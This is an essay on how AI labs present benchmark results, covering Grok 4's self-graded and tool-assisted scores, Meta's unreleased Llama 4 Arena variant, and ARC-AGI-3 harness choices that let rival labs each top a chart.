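xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, five months after the Grok 3 dispute, and again called its model the world's smartest AI. Much of the case rested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many fields. Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone and 38.6% with tools. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel and compares their answers, scored 44.4%. One summary of the launch charts on X gave only the 44.4%, next to 26.9% for the best rival.

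Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured Grok 4 at 24%. That supports xAI's figure for the model alone, because a score on 2,500 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Even 24% was a record at the time. The complaint is therefore about emphasis, because the score that led the charts was for a team of agents and was 19 points higher than the score for the model alone.

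xAI also reported scores on AIME and HMMT for which Grok 4 could write and run Python code. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, a review that xAI paid for but did not control, rejects this setting because the examiners meant contestants to work by hand. One AIME 2025 question asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. There are about 387 million triples, so a short program can find the answer by counting. Without code, no model had solved it when Epoch wrote its review.

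Even among scores with Python, Grok 4's lead depended on which OpenAI score it was compared with. The summary on X lists 100% for Grok 4 on AIME 2025 and 98.4% for the runner-up, which matches OpenAI's (2025) published score for o3 with Python. But OpenAI had also published 99.5% for the smaller o4-mini, and 100% for both models when the answer was chosen by a vote of eight attempts. If Grok 4's 100% came from the multi-agent Heavy version, as seems likely, the scores from voting were the closer comparison, and the result was a tie.

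Grading was a separate problem on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six proof problems worth up to 7 points each. xAI graded Grok 4 Heavy's proofs itself and reported a score of 62%. According to Epoch, xAI said that Heavy reliably solved three of the problems. Those are worth 21 of the 42 points, or 50%, and the runner-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think, scored 49%. Nearly all of Heavy's lead therefore came from partial credit that xAI gave for two harder proofs. Epoch's reviewer found a mistake in one and was inclined to grade the other more harshly. Epoch would prefer outside graders who use a common rubric and do not know which model wrote each proof, but noted that "no company today meets" this standard.

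Epoch still concluded that Grok 4 was the best model at contest problems that reward long calculation. In independent tests without Python, it averaged 88% on 105 such problems, against 85% for the best earlier models. Epoch called this lead of about three problems a small step forward.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

xAI sold access to Grok 4 Heavy for $300 a month, but Meta got its best-known Llama 4 score from a model that the public could not download.

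Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which visitors vote between two anonymous replies. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417, enough for second place. That rating belonged to a version Meta had tuned for conversation, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The Arena added the released model, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, some days later, and it ranked around 32nd. Meta had called the tuned model an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, but the Arena's organisers said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

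In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the Arena had let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. They counted 27 private Meta variants in a single month before the Llama 4 release. Picking the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if the variants are all equally good, because the highest of 27 equally noisy ratings will, on average, be about two standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 5 rating points, the inflation is about 10 points.

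Real variants do differ, however, and a lab has good reason to find out which one people prefer and release it. Only the part of the winning score that came from luck is misleading, and new votes on the chosen variant would remove it. Meta's case was worse because it released a different variant from the one that was ranked.

Most of the researchers who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, a company with its own models in the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few votes. They disclose this. The Arena's organisers replied that every company was welcome to submit more models, and that a company that chose to do so was not treating the others unfairly. This partly answers the complaint about unequal access, but not the one about unpublished scores.

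Private testing also gives a company more data on what the Arena's visitors ask and prefer. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that rankings of this kind measure how persuasive typical users find a reply, not how well a model does long and consequential work. This conclusion is too sweeping as a general rule, but it fits Llama 4, where Meta tuned a model to please voters and gained about 30 places.

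### One test, two harnesses, two winners

By 2026 the main argument was about harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scores a model on how few actions it needs compared with people who are new to the game. To score well, a model has to remember what it learns from move to move, and the harness determines how much it can keep.

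In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries only its own written notes from one move to the next. The alternative, the "provider adapter", uses the model developer's memory features. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries (compaction).

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
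| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 97.7% (probably) |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores. For November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the scores for OpenAI's model in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and Fable's 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which does not name the harness, but that score is so far above 79% that Fable almost certainly had an adapter.

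Fable 5.2 leads by about 9 points on the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about 2 with the adapters, so OpenAI and Anthropic could each publish an accurate chart with its own model on top. The 2-point lead is less informative, though, because both scores are close to the maximum.

OpenAI's September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% near the top without mentioning the harness there. Compared with the 7.8% that ARC Prize recorded for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it looks like a gain of 92 points in two months. On ARC Prize's own harness the gain was 55 points, which is still very large. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. OpenAI had already tried the same two memory features on GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached only 38% on the public games, so the newer model must account for much of the 99.9%.

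### Why labs defend their best settings

The experiment with Sol is also the best evidence for the labs' side. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that ARC Prize's harness had understated the model. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, as it does in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

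Using the adapter is very different from Grok 3's 64-answer vote, which raised a score with far more computing. GPT-6 Astra's best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for its best run on the standard harness. Across reasoning-effort settings, its standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but its adapter score ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%. Customers who use OpenAI's normal products get the memory features anyway, so the adapter score is more relevant to them.

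ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted much of this argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings open to every developer. Different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

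A custom harness built outside the labs shows why Chollet draws the line there. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% this way, on the same public games where it had scored 13% and 38%. Part of the gain came from rerunning every game that scored below 80, this time at a higher effort setting, and keeping the better result. The 95% is good evidence of what Sol can do with expert help, but not of how it compares with a rival that did not get the same help.

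Prompts can affect scores as much as memory does. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Grok 4 often gave MathArena only an answer when the question required a proof. Epoch AI reports that a short prompt from Grok 4's own training raised its score from 12% to 21%. MathArena published both results, and even the higher score was poor.

Labs also point out that they disclose their methods. When OpenAI announced o4-mini's 99.5% on AIME with Python, it presented the score as a sign of how well the model uses tools, and warned in the same paragraph that such results "should not be compared" with those of models without tools. In notes on the page, OpenAI added that it ran all its models at high effort, averaged a customer-service test over five runs and blocked some websites where a model had found answers. It also acknowledged that outsiders may not be able to reproduce the web-browsing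 scores exactly.

### Is the small print enough?

People who looked closely at the GPT-6 Astra launch could find both ARC-AGI-3 scores that day, because ARC Prize published them. The developer Simon Willison repeated them in a blog post, which also gave the cost of each run and noted that Anthropic's Fable 5 had no published result. Eight weeks later, the news site EconoTimes (2026) was still explaining the difference between the two scores to a general audience. Willison's post also lists a score of 99.2% on a reverse-engineering test "within four attempts", so the number of tries still varies between scores in a single launch.

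Disclosure is most useful when readers can work out the comparable number from it. Readers could get Grok 3's single-attempt score from xAI's two-tone bars, but not o3-mini's majority-vote score, which the chart left out. Meta's label "experimental chat version" showed that the ranked model was unusual, but not how the ordinary one would have scored. I think a disclosure like Meta's is too weak to support a headline claim, even if it is honestly worded.

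Footnotes also do not usually mention the tests a lab left out. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI gave no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, although OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence depends on such work. But leaving out a test can be reasonable. In February 2026 OpenAI judged that SWE-bench Verified, on which it had claimed a record for GPT-5, was no longer a useful test. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Those faults affect every lab's scores, so the decision does not look self-serving.

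### How hard should a lab try on a rival's behalf?

OpenAI's November 2026 charts for GPT-6.2 show price as well as score, which makes effort much more visible than it was on the bar charts of 2025. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had similar best scores on most of the charts, but that OpenAI's models reached any given score far more cheaply. He still called the charts "somewhat selected". The first shows Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, where it is extremely expensive, and some charts include only OpenAI's models.

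Maximum effort can help Anthropic too. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 came first on Artificial Analysis's general index with a score of 65, averaging 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. At the lower "xhigh" setting, according to Mowshowitz, it scores 62 and ties with its main rivals. Maximum effort therefore gives Fable the top score but makes it look wasteful on a chart of costs, and few customers would use that setting for everyday work.

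When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, it compared the model with rivals on RoboDojo, a robot-control test, using the same harness for all of them. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's results also include a few tests on which its cheaper Opus 5.5 did better than Fable. That is some evidence against the charge that labs publish only favorable results, although losing to its own product does a lab little harm.

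A shared harness may not be neutral, either. If Fable's 97.7% did come from an adapter, moving to the standard harness lowers its score by 19 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30. ARC Prize can reasonably reply that a capable model should manage with its own notes. The standard score then measures that skill as well as the ability to solve the games.

Giving every model its best settings causes other problems. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Sol's score was for the public games, while Opus 5's was for ARC Prize's semi-private set. Sol found the semi-private set harder, scoring 7.8% on it with the official harness, compared with 13.3% on the public games. If the new settings raised Sol's score by the same proportion on both sets, it would have scored about 22% on the semi-private set, below Opus 5. Opus 5 may also have had room to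 improve, because ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window allowed for only one effort level, below the maximum.

### Who should run the tests?

Outside testers have less reason to favour a model, but they depend on the labs for access and sometimes for money. Epoch AI had only limited access to Grok 4 Heavy because xAI had not opened it to developers. The version on xAI's website tended to look up solutions online. xAI was also paying for the review. Epoch still called some of xAI's charts misleading, so the payment does not seem to have bought a favourable verdict.

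A tester that is independent of the labs can still have rules that favour some of them. Meta did not run Chatbot Arena or cast the votes, but the Arena's policy on private testing let Meta choose which of its scores to publish. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. They also recommend limiting how many variants a company can test at once, and suggest a maximum of three.

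A lab can also influence coverage without changing a score, by giving some people early access to a model. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts had seen the model before its release and sceptics had not, and called this sound marketing but often misleading. But ARC Prize also had early results, and it published the 62.7% on the same day that OpenAI advertised the 99.9%.
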